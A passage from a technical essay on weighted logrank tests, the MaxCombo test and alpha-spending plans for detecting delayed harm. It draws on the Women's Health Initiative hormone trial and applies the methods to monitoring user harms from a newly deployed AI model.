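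The reason is how Magirr and Burman built their weights. At every event while a user on the new model is at risk, the sum Σw(O − E) loses w/n, the user's weighted share of the expected count, where n is the number of users at risk in both groups combined. If the user is harmed, the sum gains w. In the ordinary logrank test, a user harmed late adds less in total than one harmed early, because more has been subtracted by then.

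Magirr and Burman increase the weight just fast enough to offset these subtractions until t*, so every harm before t* adds exactly 1. To do this, they multiply the weight by n/(n − 1) at each event, and the product of these factors is 1/S. After t* the weight stays fixed, and later harms again add slightly less. A late harm therefore never counts as worse than an early one, which protects against false alarms about a model that is never worse overall.

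When harms are rare, n is so large that the subtractions are close to zero. The weights have almost nothing to offset, so they barely grow. Each harm also adds almost exactly its weight to the sum, so any test that favours late harms counts them as worse than early ones. A developer therefore has to choose between favouring late harms and keeping Magirr and Burman's safeguard against this.

Modest weights would not noticeably change the test's power for rare harms, but they could help with a common outcome, such as a first complaint if half of all users eventually make one. Magirr and Jiménez (2021), in *Designing Group Sequential Clinical Trials When a Delayed Effect Is Anticipated*, redesigned a real lung cancer trial in which they expected about two thirds of the patients to die. To reach 90% power with a delayed effect, the modestly weighted test needed 150 patients per group and the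 ordinary logrank test needed 180. *Robust modestly weighted log-rank tests* (2024) warns of a considerable loss of power if an effect comes early and fades.

The Fleming–Harrington weights also simplify, but more usefully. With N users at the start and no dropouts, 1 − S after k events is k/N. The constant N cancels out of Z, so the FH(0,1) weight is k, the number of harm events so far. The 500th event counts about ten times as much as the 50th, even though S has barely changed. The other factor, S^ρ, stays near 1 whatever ρ is, so only γ affects the test. FH(1,0), meant for early effects, becomes the ordinary logrank test, and FH(1,1) becomes FH(0,1).

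A ramp or a period of zero weight depends on time rather than on S, so rare harms leave it unchanged.

### The running example with weights

For FH(0,1), let D be the total number of events and f the post-onset share. Replacing the sums with integrals gives

expected Z = (θ√D / 2) × (√3/2) × f(2 − f)

The formula for the ordinary logrank test has f in place of the last two factors, so FH(0,1) has the larger expected Z whenever f is below about 0.85. In the running example, that happens when the harm starts after about week 5.

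The table gives the expected Z at week 26, with the power of a single look in brackets. In the last column, the new model causes 15 events a week for the first eight weeks and 10 a week after that.

| Test | Harm at once | Harm after 12 weeks | Harm after 18 weeks | Harm only in first 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logrank, or modest weights | 5.1 (over 99%) | 2.9 (82%) | 1.7 (39%) | 1.7 (39%) |
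| FH(0,0.5) | 4.8 (over 99%) | 3.4 (92%) | 2.2 (58%) | 1.0 (16%) |
| FH(0,1) | 4.4 (99%) | 3.5 (94%) | 2.4 (67%) | 0.5 (8%) |
| Ramp over 12 weeks | 4.7 (over 99%) | 3.4 (92%) | 2.0 (52%) | 0.7 (10%) |
| No weight for 12 weeks | 3.7 (96%) | 3.7 (96%) | 2.2 (61%) | 0 (2.5%) |

FH(0,1) recovers much of the power that the logrank test loses to a delay. With an 18-week delay, it reaches 80% power at about week 28, while the logrank test takes until week 34.

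But FH(0,1) rarely detects early harm that fades. The logrank test has the same expected Z in the last two columns, because both have 40 extra events among 560. FH(0,1) has a 67% chance of detecting them if they come in the last eight weeks and an 8% chance if they come in the first eight, though the same number of people are hurt in both cases. A developer deciding whether to keep the model may care more about late harm, since it is still going on, but anyone who joins later will also go through the dangerous first eight weeks.

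Even when harm starts immediately and lasts, weighting late events more heavily delays its detection. The logrank test reaches 80% power just before week 8. FH(0,1) reaches it in the middle of week 11, and the test that ignores the first 12 weeks doesn't reach it until about week 20. Between weeks 8 and 20, the new model harms about 180 users in the study, 60 more than the old model would have.

For a developer who wants weights, a ramp has a practical advantage over FH(0,1). Fleming–Harrington weights depend on when events happen in each study, and Izmirlian cites a warning that this makes results from different trials impossible to compare. A company that tests several model changes a year would probably want the same rule each time, and a ramp that gives full weight from week 12 applies the same weights in every study.

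### The Women's Health Initiative trial

The hormone trial discussed earlier was part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme on the health of older women. It is a rare case in which a weighted test and an ordinary one gave different results about a real harm while the trial was running. Between 1993 and 1998, the trial enrolled 16,608 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. The investigators randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. They hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease but feared they would cause breast cancer.

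Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), who worked on the trial, describe its plan in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*. The designers believed that hormones take years to have their full effect, so a difference in the first year or two was more likely to be due to chance. They therefore gave each event a weight that rose steadily with the time since the woman joined, from zero to 1 over three years for heart disease, stroke and fractures, and over ten years for cancer and death. No woman had been in the trial for ten years when it stopped, so no breast cancer got full weight. A cancer five years after joining counted five times as much as one after a single year.

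A monitoring board reviewed the data every six months from late 1997, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. The one-sided error rate was 0.025 for benefit and 0.05 for harm, because the volunteers were mostly healthy and needed more protection from harm. Breast cancer was tested at the full 0.05, and each of the other harms had a stricter boundary to account for the number of diseases tested.

Before stopping the trial, the board required both a crossing of one of these boundaries and a Z for the "global index" that showed some overall harm. The index counted each woman's first serious event of any monitored kind. The trial's statisticians had shown the board's members invented results and asked whether they would stop, to find out what evidence would persuade them.

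The assumption that effects would appear late soon looked wrong for heart disease. In August 1998, another trial of the same hormones, in women who already had heart disease, reported more heart disease events in the first year of use. The interim data from the Women's Health Initiative showed similar early harm, but the weighted tests were insensitive to it because an event in a woman's first year had an average weight of only one sixth. The board asked for ordinary logrank tests alongside the weighted ones in every later report.

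By early 2000, the ordinary test statistics for heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the lungs had passed 1.96 in the direction of harm, but none had crossed its boundary for repeated looks. The board arranged for the women to be told about the risks in 2000 and again in 2001, but let the trial continue.

The tenth look used data up to 28 February 2002. In this trial, a negative Z means harm from the hormones.

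| Outcome | Cases, hormones | Cases, placebo | Weighted Z | Unweighted Z | Boundary for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.05 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −2.09 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −2.41 | −3.25 |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.23 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −2.38 | −1.00 |

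Breast cancer crossed its boundary only on the weighted test. With ordinary logrank tests throughout, no single disease would have crossed at this look, although lung clots would have missed by only 0.02. The statisticians then ran an extra analysis with two more months of data, and the weighted Z for breast cancer weakened to −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board recommended stopping the trial, about three years early.

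The yearly counts show why the two tests disagreed. They come from the original report of the results, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), and include the two extra months. The other columns are a rough reconstruction, with expected counts based on the women's time in the trial and each year weighted by its midpoint. As in the rest of the running example, a positive number means harm.

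| Year since joining | Breast cancers, hormones | Breast cancers, placebo | Observed minus expected | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 17 | −3.3 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | −2.6 | 1.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 28 | 23 | +1.9 | 2.5 | +4.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | +8.3 | 3.5 | +28.9 |
| 5 | 34 | 12 | +10.2 | 4.5 | +45.9 |
| 6 and later | 27 | 20 | +1.3 | 6 | +7.7 |
| Total | 166 | 124 | +15.7 | | +81.7 |

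Dividing each total by its standard deviation gives a Z of about 1.8 without weights and 2.6 with them. In the first two years, the hormone group had fewer cancers than expected. This early shortfall offsets more than a quarter of the later excess without weights, but about 6% with them.

The excess in heart cases, by contrast, appeared early. In the first year, the hormone group had 43 cases and the placebo group had 23. That difference of 20 was nearly half of the total excess when the trial stopped. Because the test's weights ramped up over three years, those first-year cases counted for very little.

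The designers guessed right about breast cancer and wrong about heart disease, even though they had decades of earlier research. An AI developer has far less evidence about when a chatbot's harms appear. The trial supports choosing weights separately for each kind of harm and running an ordinary logrank test alongside the weighted tests from the start. Adding one midway is awkward because a second test creates a second chance of a false alarm. Anderson and colleagues accept that changing a plan in response to the data can inflate error rates, but they defend this change on ethical grounds and because evidence from outside the trial supported it.

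### The argument over which result to publish

The trial stopped because of the weighted test, but the investigators published an unweighted analysis, which gave a hazard ratio for breast cancer of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.59). They reported the weighted Z only in their account of how the trial ended. Readers therefore saw a result on the edge of statistical significance, although the test specified in the plan gave a two-sided P value of about 0.001.

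Anderson and colleagues explain that they wanted a simple estimate that doctors could interpret. They also preferred one method for every outcome, and didn't want to report heart disease using weights based on an assumption the data had contradicted. They concede that their choice "created room for doubts" about breast cancer, and that showing the planned analysis beside the simple one might have prevented those doubts.

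The doubts persisted, and the critical review *Part 2. The Women's Health Initiative* argues that there are not enough data if a finding is significant by one method and only almost significant by another. This complaint would be fair if the investigators had tried both methods and kept the one they liked, but they chose the weights years before they saw any results. The two tests also answer different questions. If the harm is late, a test for late harm should give a stronger result than a test for average harm.

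The review's better objection is that women who knew they were taking hormones, and their doctors, may have searched harder for tumours, which no weighting scheme can correct for. Mainly because the hormones often caused bleeding, clinic gynaecologists learned the treatment of about 40% of the women on hormones, compared with 7% of those on placebo. By the review's calculation, finding hidden cancers in an extra 0.08% of women each year would explain the whole difference. The investigators had argued in an earlier report that any such bias was probably small, partly because women in both groups had mammograms at nearly the same rate. The review disputes this because many women stopped having the trial's mammograms when they stopped their pills. In AI monitoring, reviewers who recognise the new model by its style could introduce a similar bias.

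Later data strengthened the breast cancer result without any need for weights. Cancer World reports that after 20 years of follow-up there were 585 cases in the hormone group and 447 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.13 to 1.45.

In November 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced the removal of prominent warnings from hormone products and described the trial's original finding as a "statistically non-significant" increase. That description fits the unweighted analysis that the investigators chose to publish, but not the test used to stop the trial. The FDA has since approved new labels for six products that leave breast cancer out of the most prominent warning.

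The leaders of the National Lung Screening Trial similarly monitored deaths with a weighted test, then reported the crude risk ratio because it was easier to understand. Izmirlian shows that a weighted test has a matching estimate, an average of the log hazard ratio with the same weights. In the running example with a 12-week delay, FH(0,1) weights give an average hazard ratio of about 1.40, compared with 1.27 for the ordinary average and 1.5 for the true ratio after onset. All three are valid, but a developer who rolls back a model because of a weighted test should publish the weighted result, the weights and the ordinary hazard ratio together. Otherwise, outsiders may conclude that the rollback was unjustified.

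### How much information a weighted look holds

The alpha-spending boundaries from earlier also work for weighted tests, because the Fleming–Harrington statistics have independent increments in large samples, as Brummel and Gillen note. The same is true of fixed ramps and periods of zero weight. What changes is the information fraction, which no longer matches the share of planned events. For a weighted test, it is

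information fraction = Σw²V so far / Σw²V planned for the final look

Early events have small weights, and the test's information is the sum of the squared weights, so an early look has less information than the event count suggests. For rare harms, the FH(0,1) weight is the number of events so far. The sum of its squares grows with the cube of that number, so a look at half the planned events has (1/2)³, or 12.5%, of the final information.

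The table assumes that the two models in the running example are equally harmful, with 20 events a week between them.

| Test | Information at week 13 | Information at week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logrank | 50% | 77% |
| FH(0,0.5) | 25% | 59% |
| FH(0,1) | 12.5% | 46% |
| Ramp over 12 weeks | 28% | 67% |
| No weight for 12 weeks | 7% | 57% |

If the first 12 weeks get no weight, the look at week 13 uses only one of the 14 weeks of events that will eventually count, or 20 events out of 280 (7%). The O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary at this look is above 8, but Z can't exceed 4.5 with 20 events, even if all of them fall on the new model, so the test cannot signal harm at this look. With Pocock-type spending, the boundary is 2.76, and the test would cross it if 17 of the 20 events fell on the new model.

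A developer who used the event count instead would put the information fraction at 50%. Pocock-type spending would then use up 62% of the allowed false alarm rate on a look with only one week of usable data. The boundary for the final look would also be wrong, because it would assume a correlation of 0.71 between the two looks when the real one is 0.27. This would raise the overall false alarm rate only slightly, from 2.5% to about 2.8%, and the alpha wasted on the earlier look is the bigger problem.

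Magirr and Jiménez work through a less extreme example with modest weights and invented data, in which a negative Z favors the drug. The first look comes after 122 of 203 planned deaths, which is 60% of the deaths but 48% of the information. The correct calculation uses the information fraction and allots 0.0027 of the 0.025 error rate to this look, while the fraction of deaths would have allotted about 0.0047. Z is −1.22, far short of the boundary of −2.78. At the second look, after 170 deaths and with 74% of the information, Z is −2.72, which crosses the boundary of −2.44.

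The information fraction also depends on when people join. Suppose that half of the users in each group start in week 0 and half in week 8, and that the test ignores each user's first 12 weeks. By week 13, 180 of an eventual 440 events have occurred, or 41%. Only 10 of those events have any weight, out of an eventual 200, so the test has 5% of its eventual information. If everyone had started in week 0, the 180th event would have come in week 9, when the test would have had no information. *On information fraction for Fleming‐Harrington type weighted log‐rank tests* (2021) warns that trial designers often overlook the gap between the share of events and the share of information.

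The developer must forecast the study's final weighted variance to calculate the information fraction, and errors in this forecast can matter more than they do for the ordinary test. Suppose the plan assumes 520 events, but only 416 will occur. At 260 events, the logrank test's true information fraction is 63% instead of the planned 50%. For FH(0,1), it is 24%, nearly twice the planned 12.5%.

Brummel and Gillen recommend re-estimating the patterns of entry and survival at each look, then updating the forecast and the timing of later looks. This can work well in a large, steady study. Izmirlian reports that the forecasts in the National Lung Screening Trial, which planned for 25,000 people in each group, never moved by more than 5%. A developer whose user numbers change sharply from month to month should expect larger revisions.

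## The MaxCombo test

The monitoring board of the hormone trial ended up reading two Z values for every disease, because nobody could be sure whether harm would come early or late. The MaxCombo test combines such Z values into a single test with a known false alarm rate. The developer chooses several weighted logrank tests in advance, computes them all on the same data, and compares the largest Z with a threshold high enough to account for having picked the largest.

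### Setting the threshold

With L tests, the threshold c is the value that solves

P(Z_1 < c, Z_2 < c, …, Z_L < c) = 1 − α

when the two models are equally harmful. If two tests had nothing in common, c would be 2.24 for a one-sided alpha of 0.025. But the tests use the same harm events, so their Z values tend to be high or low together, and a lower threshold is enough. In large samples the Z values are jointly normal, so the only other thing the developer needs is their correlation. For two tests with weights w_a and w_b, it is

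Corr(Z_a, Z_b) = Σw_a w_b V / √(Σw_a² V × Σw_b² V)

Wang and colleagues point out a shortcut for Fleming–Harrington weights. The covariance in the numerator equals the variance of a third test, whose rho and gamma are the averages of the other two tests' values. For the logrank test and FH(0,1), the third test is FH(0,0.5).

When harms are rare, the logrank weight is 1 and the FH(0,1) weight is k, the number of harm events so far. Each V is about 1/4 and cancels. With D events in total,

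Corr = Σk / √(D × Σk²) ≈ (D²/2) / √(D × D³/3) = √3/2 = 0.87

The result doesn't depend on D or on how fast the events arrive. Wang and colleagues simulated cancer trials in which more than half of the patients had events, and the correlation was 0.83 to 0.85.

If the two Z values have a correlation of 0.87, the threshold for the larger one is 2.13. A developer who compared the larger Z value with 1.96 instead would have a false alarm rate of about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues deliberately made this error in trials with two looks, applying the logrank test's own boundaries to the larger Z, and got rates of 3.8–3.9%. Boundaries based on the correlations brought the rate back to 2.5%.

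Either test alone would need only about 10% more events to reach 90% power at the higher threshold of 2.13 than at 1.96. Combining the two therefore requires at most about 10% more events than correctly guessing the better test and using it alone.

The formula works for any weights fixed in advance. If events arrive steadily for 26 weeks, the logrank test and a test whose weights ramp up over 12 weeks have a correlation of 0.92, and the threshold is 2.09.

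### Four tests that become two

*A modified weighted log-rank test for confirmatory trials* lists the four members of the usual MaxCombo as FH(0,0), FH(1,0), FH(0,1) and FH(1,1). They are meant to cover constant, early, late and middle effects, respectively. In a cancer trial where 70% of the patients die and nobody drops out, the early test FH(1,0) and the late test FH(0,1) differ enough that their correlation is only 0.68.

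As noted in the previous section, when harms are rare, FH(1,0) is almost the same as the ordinary logrank test, and FH(1,1) is almost the same as FH(0,1). In the running example, the correlation within each pair is above 0.999999, so the four-member test is effectively the two-member test, with the same threshold of 2.13. Including the duplicates doesn't make the test worse, but it doesn't make it more sensitive to early harm either, because no member gives noticeably more weight to early events.

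Adding such a member requires a weight that doesn't depend on S. One choice falls steadily from 1 at the first event to 0 at the last, the mirror image of FH(0,1). The threshold for three tests is then 2.25.

### Power in the running example

The table again assumes one look at week 26.

| Test | Threshold | Harm at once | Harm after 12 weeks | Harm after 18 weeks | Harm only in first 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
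| Ordinary logrank | 1.96 | over 99% | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| FH(0,1) | 1.96 | 99% | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| MaxCombo: logrank and FH(0,0.5) | 2.08 | over 99% | 91% | 54% | 35% |
| MaxCombo: logrank and FH(0,1) | 2.13 | over 99% | 92% | 62% | 33% |
| MaxCombo: logrank, FH(0,1) and its mirror image | 2.25 | over 99% | 90% | 57% | 57% |

Combining the logrank test with FH(0,1) keeps most of FH(0,1)'s advantage on late harm and avoids its very low power against harm that comes early and fades. The three-member version loses a few more points of power on late harm but does much better on early harm. It looks like the best of the five tests for a developer who doesn't know when harm will appear.

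This is typical. *Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations* reports that the power of a maximum test is usually just below that of its best member. So a MaxCombo can't detect a pattern well if none of its members can. *Sample size calculation comparing two survival curves* (2026) gives an example, using trials sized by a different method to have 80% power. MaxCombo kept its false positive rate at 5%, but its power was far above 80% when the drug's benefit grew over time and far below when the benefit shrank.

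*lifelines-hc* (2026) shows the same thing on real data from four trials in which the logrank test had found no significant difference. In a lung cancer trial with a delayed benefit, the logrank P value was 0.351 and the MaxCombo P value was 0.000025. MaxCombo found no significant difference in the other three trials, and in two of them its P value was higher than the logrank test's because of the raised threshold. The paper's own method, built to detect differences confined to a few short periods, gave P values of 0.014 or less in all four trials. These results are a poor guide to how the method would do elsewhere, since four trials are a small sample and a difference in a few short periods may not matter to patients.

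### Several looks

With repeated looks, the boundaries have to allow for two kinds of overlap at once, between tests and between looks. Three correlations cover every case. Two tests at the same look have the correlation given above. One test at two looks has the correlation √(V_i/V_j), where V is now that test's own weighted variance. For test A at an early look and test B at a later one, the correlation is a product:

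Corr(A early, B late) = Corr(A early, B early) × Corr(B early, B late)

This holds because B's later sum is its earlier sum plus a step that is independent of both that earlier sum and A's earlier value. A's earlier value is therefore related to B's later sum only through B's earlier sum.

In the running example, with equally harmful models and looks at weeks 13 and 26, the correlations are:

| | Logrank, week 26 | FH(0,1), week 26 |
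|---|---|---|
| Logrank, week 13 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| FH(0,1), week 13 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

FH(0,1) at week 13 predicts the final logrank result better than it predicts its own final result, because most of its final weight falls on events after week 13.

The step-by-step integration described earlier no longer works, because the largest Z doesn't have independent increments. With two tests and four looks, the calculation requires probabilities from an eight-dimensional normal distribution. Wang and colleagues used software that estimates these partly by random sampling, so the answer varies slightly from run to run. They ran each calculation five times and took the median.

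An alpha-spending function also needs an information fraction, and each member of the MaxCombo has its own. At week 13, the logrank test has 50% of its final information and FH(0,1) has 12.5%. Zhao and colleagues' R package, gsDesign2, uses the smallest fraction among the members, while Wang and colleagues used the share of planned events. Both choices keep the overall false alarm rate at alpha if the boundaries are calculated from the full set of correlations.

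The choice strongly affects early detection. With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the smallest-fraction rule gives a boundary of about 6.3 at week 13, so the logrank member would need a split of roughly 181 events to 79 to signal. Using the share of events instead gives a boundary of about 3.1, which requires a split of roughly 155 to 105. With Pocock-type spending, the two boundaries are 2.74 and 2.32. A developer who uses the software's default with the usual spending function may not notice that this effectively cancels the first look.

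### Seven tests compared

Zhao and colleagues ran the fullest published comparison, using a simulated trial of 698 patients. Four of their tests appeared in the previous section. Patients join over one year, and the trial ends after three. MaxCombo here combines the logrank test with FH(0,0.5). Of two further tests that are not logrank tests, one compares the average time patients stay alive during the first 24 months, and the other compares the share still alive at 24 months.

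The first four columns show power. The last shows the false positive rate, nominally 2.5%, for a drug that is worse early and never better overall.

| Test | No delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | Early harm, then benefit | Never better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logrank | 87.5% | 80.4% | 72.4% | 69.1% | 1.8% |
| FH(0,0.5) | 84.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 88.7% | 4.1% |
| MaxCombo | 86.7% | 84.8% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 3.3% |
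| Modest weights, t* of 12 months | 86.8% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 2.5% |
| No weight for 3 months | 80.3% | 89.3% | 82.7% | 95.8% | 20.4% |
| Average time alive | 82.0% | 63.7% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 1.1% |
| Share alive at 24 months | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 2.5% |

These figures come from formulas, and a million simulated trials per test and scenario agreed with them to within a percentage point.

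With or without a delay, MaxCombo is never the best test, but it is always within five points of the best. Modest weights do slightly better than MaxCombo in all three of those columns and have no problem in the last one. That would be enough reason to choose them for many cancer trials, but not for a deployed model, because modest weights are the same as the ordinary logrank test when harms are rare.

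These results understate the effect of delay because two-year survival is held fixed, so a drug that starts working later must have a stronger effect once it starts. The hazard ratio is about 0.76 with no delay, 0.72 after a three-month delay and 0.68 after a six-month delay. If it had stayed at 0.76 after the six-month delay, the logrank test's power would have been roughly 45% instead of 72%, and the other tests would have lost power too. In the running example, the hazard ratio after onset is always 1.5, so delay reduces power much more. A developer has no reason to expect harm to be stronger when it appears later.

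### When late weights mislead

The last column of the table shows the main objection to MaxCombo. The drug in that scenario raises the hazard by 50% for three months, lowers it by 50% for the next three, and has no effect after that. At six months the same share of patients is alive in both groups. The share alive is never higher in the drug group, and for most of the first six months it is lower.

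A test that ignores the first three months measures only the recovery. Its result favors the drug 20.4% of the time, eight times the nominal rate. FH(0,0.5) also gives the early deaths too little weight, though less drastically, and MaxCombo has part of the same problem because it includes FH(0,0.5).

This is consistent with the earlier finding that weighted tests keep their false alarm rate, because that guarantee covers two groups with the same hazard at all times. Critics want it to cover any drug that is never better overall, a condition they call the strong null hypothesis. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that the two conditions differ because a drug can lower the hazard for a limited period without lowering the total risk at any time.

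For harm monitoring, the signs are reversed, and the model at risk of a wrong verdict is one that postpones harm. Suppose the old model in the running example causes 10 harm events a week. The new model causes 5 a week for eight weeks, 15 a week for the next eight and 10 a week from then on. By week 16 both groups have 160 events. The new model has never been behind, and its users were harmed later, if at all. At week 26 the chance of a signal against it is:

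| Test | Chance of signalling harm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logrank | about 2% |
| MaxCombo: logrank and FH(0,0.5) | 10% |
| MaxCombo: logrank and FH(0,1) | 12% |
| FH(0,1) | 15% |
| No weight for 12 weeks | 21% |
| No weight for 8 weeks | 52% |

Such a pattern could arise without the new model ever becoming more dangerous than the old one. Take the earlier case in which only 400 users in each group can come to harm, at 2.5% a week. Suppose the new model halves their hazard for eight weeks and then matches the old one. At the end of the eight weeks, about 362 of these users are still unharmed in the new model's group, compared with 327 in the old model's group. After that, the new model's group has about 10% more harm events every week, although no individual faces a higher hazard than under the old model. A test that ignores the first eight weeks would flag the new model about 12% of the time,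 while the MaxCombo of the logrank test and FH(0,1) would flag it only about 3% of the time.

But a developer sometimes needs this behaviour. In the earlier example of crossing hazards, the new model caused 5 events a week for 13 weeks and 15 a week after that. At week 26 the two models' totals are equal and the expected logrank Z is zero, while MaxCombo signals about 64% of the time. By then the new model is harming five more users a week than the old one, and may go on doing so. The critics would still count the signal as a false alarm, because the new model has harmed no more people in total. Whether it is false depends on what happens after week 26, which no test can determine from the data available at that point.

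### The critics and the defenders

The biostatisticians Freidlin and Korn illustrated the objection with an extreme case, a drug that multiplies the hazard by 3.53 for six months and then lowers it to 0.75 times the background level. If the background hazard is constant, survival among patients on this drug takes about five and a half years to catch up with survival among patients not taking it. A method that could produce a significant result in the drug's favor much sooner than that would be hard to defend as the main analysis of a trial.

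Magirr (2022), in *The MaxCombo Test severely inflates the type 1 error rate*, uses a real trial to make this point. He and Burman were responding to a review by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues that compared MaxCombo with the logrank test on 63 cancer studies. The tests agreed in 90% of cases, and in the rest only MaxCombo was significant. One of the trials the review highlighted had a few more early deaths on the new drug, followed by a clear benefit.

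Magirr approximately reconstructed the data and then deleted the early harm, by giving the drug group the same deaths as the control group for the first four months. Everything after that stayed as it was. The edited data are plainly no worse for the drug, and the logrank test treats them that way. MaxCombo does the opposite:

| | Original data | Early harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logrank Z | 1.79 | 1.94 |
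| FH(0,0.5) Z | 2.31 | 2.13 |
| Logrank P value, two-sided | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| MaxCombo P value, two-sided | 0.029 | 0.046 |

The early deaths on the drug made the evidence in its favour look stronger, for the reason described in the previous section. When weights start near zero and climb quickly, the test scores a death in month 1 as a better outcome than a death in month 12. Magirr recommends modest weights, which never score an earlier death as better than a later one.

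Defenders of MaxCombo reply that it controls false positives in the usual sense, which nobody disputes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also say that their modified version, which uses FH(0,0.5) in place of more extreme weights, controls them even in Freidlin and Korn's scenario. Magirr and Burman "completely disagree". Both sides have evidence, because the answer depends on the scenario. A drug that takes years to catch up is so far behind during a normal trial that a mild late weight may not make it look effective. A drug that catches up within months is easier to mistake for a good one, and Zhao and colleagues found a false positive rate of 3.3% for a mild MaxCombo, which is above the nominal rate. The title's "severely" seems too strong for that figure, but it would be fair for the test that ignores early events altogether.

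Another reply is that nobody should judge a drug by a P value alone. Statisticians from several drug companies who back the test treat it as a first step, to be followed by several estimates of the size and timing of the effect. This would expose most misleading results, since anyone who saw the survival curves would notice the early deaths, but only if people look at the curves before they act. A MaxCombo signal about a deployed model should therefore reach the decision-makers with the weekly counts for both groups and the name of the member test that caused it.

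Zhao and colleagues accept the objection but describe a case in which ignoring early events is safe. A personalised cancer vaccine takes time to make, and patients in both groups get the same treatment until it is ready, so any early difference between the groups is due to chance. A developer would be in the same position if the new model differed from the old one only in a memory feature that switches on after four weeks of use. The developer could then leave out harm in the first four weeks without hiding an early benefit. This exception will be rare because most model changes affect users from the first session.

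On balance, the objection matters less in harm monitoring than in drug approval, because a misleading signal leads only to an investigation, in which the weekly counts will show whether there was an early advantage. It is worse to miss late harm, as the logrank test does three times in five when the harm is delayed by 18 weeks.

### What regulators have said

Medical regulators have not adopted MaxCombo. The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) generally recommends the logrank test for the main analysis of survival. Where companies expect non-proportional hazards, the FDA asks them to plan for long follow-up, justify their assumptions about power and add supplementary analyses such as survival rates at fixed times. The guidance does not mention weighted logrank tests or MaxCombo. The FDA still listed it as a draft in 2026.

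The draft is stricter about monitoring for harm than about the choice of test. It recommends that every randomised cancer trial have a plan for detecting whether the drug shortens lives, even if the trial does not aim to improve survival. The company should specify in advance the hazard ratio that would signal harm, and large trials should include interim analyses early enough to limit exposure to a dangerous drug. The draft does not bind AI developers, but a harm monitor could adopt all of these recommendations without settling the debate over weights.

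European regulators have said even less about which test to use. A research project registered with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *Statistical methods for time-to-event endpoints with non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* (2022), starts from the observation that there is no consensus on the best approach. The agency's catalogue now marks the project as finalised. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025), dated 1 December, lists dozens of guidance documents for 2026 to 2028, none of them about non-proportional hazards.

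## When to look, and what an early absence of harm shows

A developer who expects some harms at once and others only after months must divide one false alarm rate (alpha) between early and late looks. Alpha used in week 6 helps catch immediate harm quickly, but it is no longer available in week 26, when a delayed harm may have produced enough events to detect.

### Dividing alpha between early and late looks

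Suppose the developer in the running example looks four times, after 6.5, 13, 19.5 and 26 weeks. If the harm starts at once, the expected logrank Z at these looks is 2.5, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.1. If it starts after 12 weeks, the expected Z is 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.9.

The table compares three ways of spending a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The third copies the harm boundary from CAST, the heart-rhythm trial, and keeps half of alpha for the end. It spends about 0.003 at each of the first three looks and 0.016 at the last.

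| Spending plan | Boundaries at the four looks | Harm at once: signal at first look | Harm at once: average wait for a signal | Harm after 12 weeks: past the boundary at last look | Harm after 18 weeks: past the boundary at last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 4.33, 2.96, 2.36, 2.01 | 4% | 14.6 weeks | 81% | 37% |
| Pocock-type | 2.37, 2.37, 2.36, 2.35 | 57% | 10.1 weeks | 70% | 25% |
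| Half kept for the end | 2.73, 2.66, 2.59, 2.04 | 43% | 11.5 weeks | 80% | 36% |

If the harm is immediate, Pocock-type spending detects it about four and a half weeks sooner than O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, sparing about 22 users in the study. If the harm starts after 12 weeks, Pocock-type spending misses it 30% of the time, compared with 19% for O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. After a miss, the developer will probably move the comparison group to the new model too, and the new model then harms ten extra users a week. If immediate and delayed harm are equally likely, the harm from the extra misses cancels out the benefit of earlier detection after about five months of further use.

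Keeping half of alpha for the end avoids most of this conflict. That plan detects immediate harm only a week and a half later than Pocock-type spending, and its power against delayed harm is about one percentage point lower than with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. It works because the boundary at a look rises slowly as the alpha spent there shrinks. Cutting the alpha at the first look from 0.009 to 0.003 raises the boundary only from 2.37 to 2.73. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function spends almost no alpha at the first look, which sets the boundary too high for most real harms to cross.

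None of the plans does well against the 18-week delay, which calls for longer follow-up or a different test.

Advice for drug trials goes further and discourages early looks. *Robust Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials With Non-proportional Hazards* (2019), by a working group from several drug companies, recommends not looking for a benefit until the trial has enrolled every patient and recorded 65–70% of its planned events. It also recommends at least six months of follow-up after the last patient joins, which is the full length of the running example. This is sensible for a company trying to prove that a drug works, but a harm monitor that followed it would let immediate harm continue for half a year.

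### A trial design with four looks

Zhao and colleagues worked out a complete design for the drug described earlier, whose effect starts after four months. About 644 patients join over the first year. The first three looks use the ordinary logrank test, and the last uses a MaxCombo of the logrank test and FH(0,0.5).

| Month of look | Expected events | Average hazard ratio | Boundary | Chance of a signal by this look |
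|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 138 | 0.84 | 6.18 | 0% |
| 20 | 268 | 0.74 | 3.37 | 18% |
| 28 | 359 | 0.70 | 2.42 | 82% |
| 36 | 426 | 0.68 | 2.02 | 99% |

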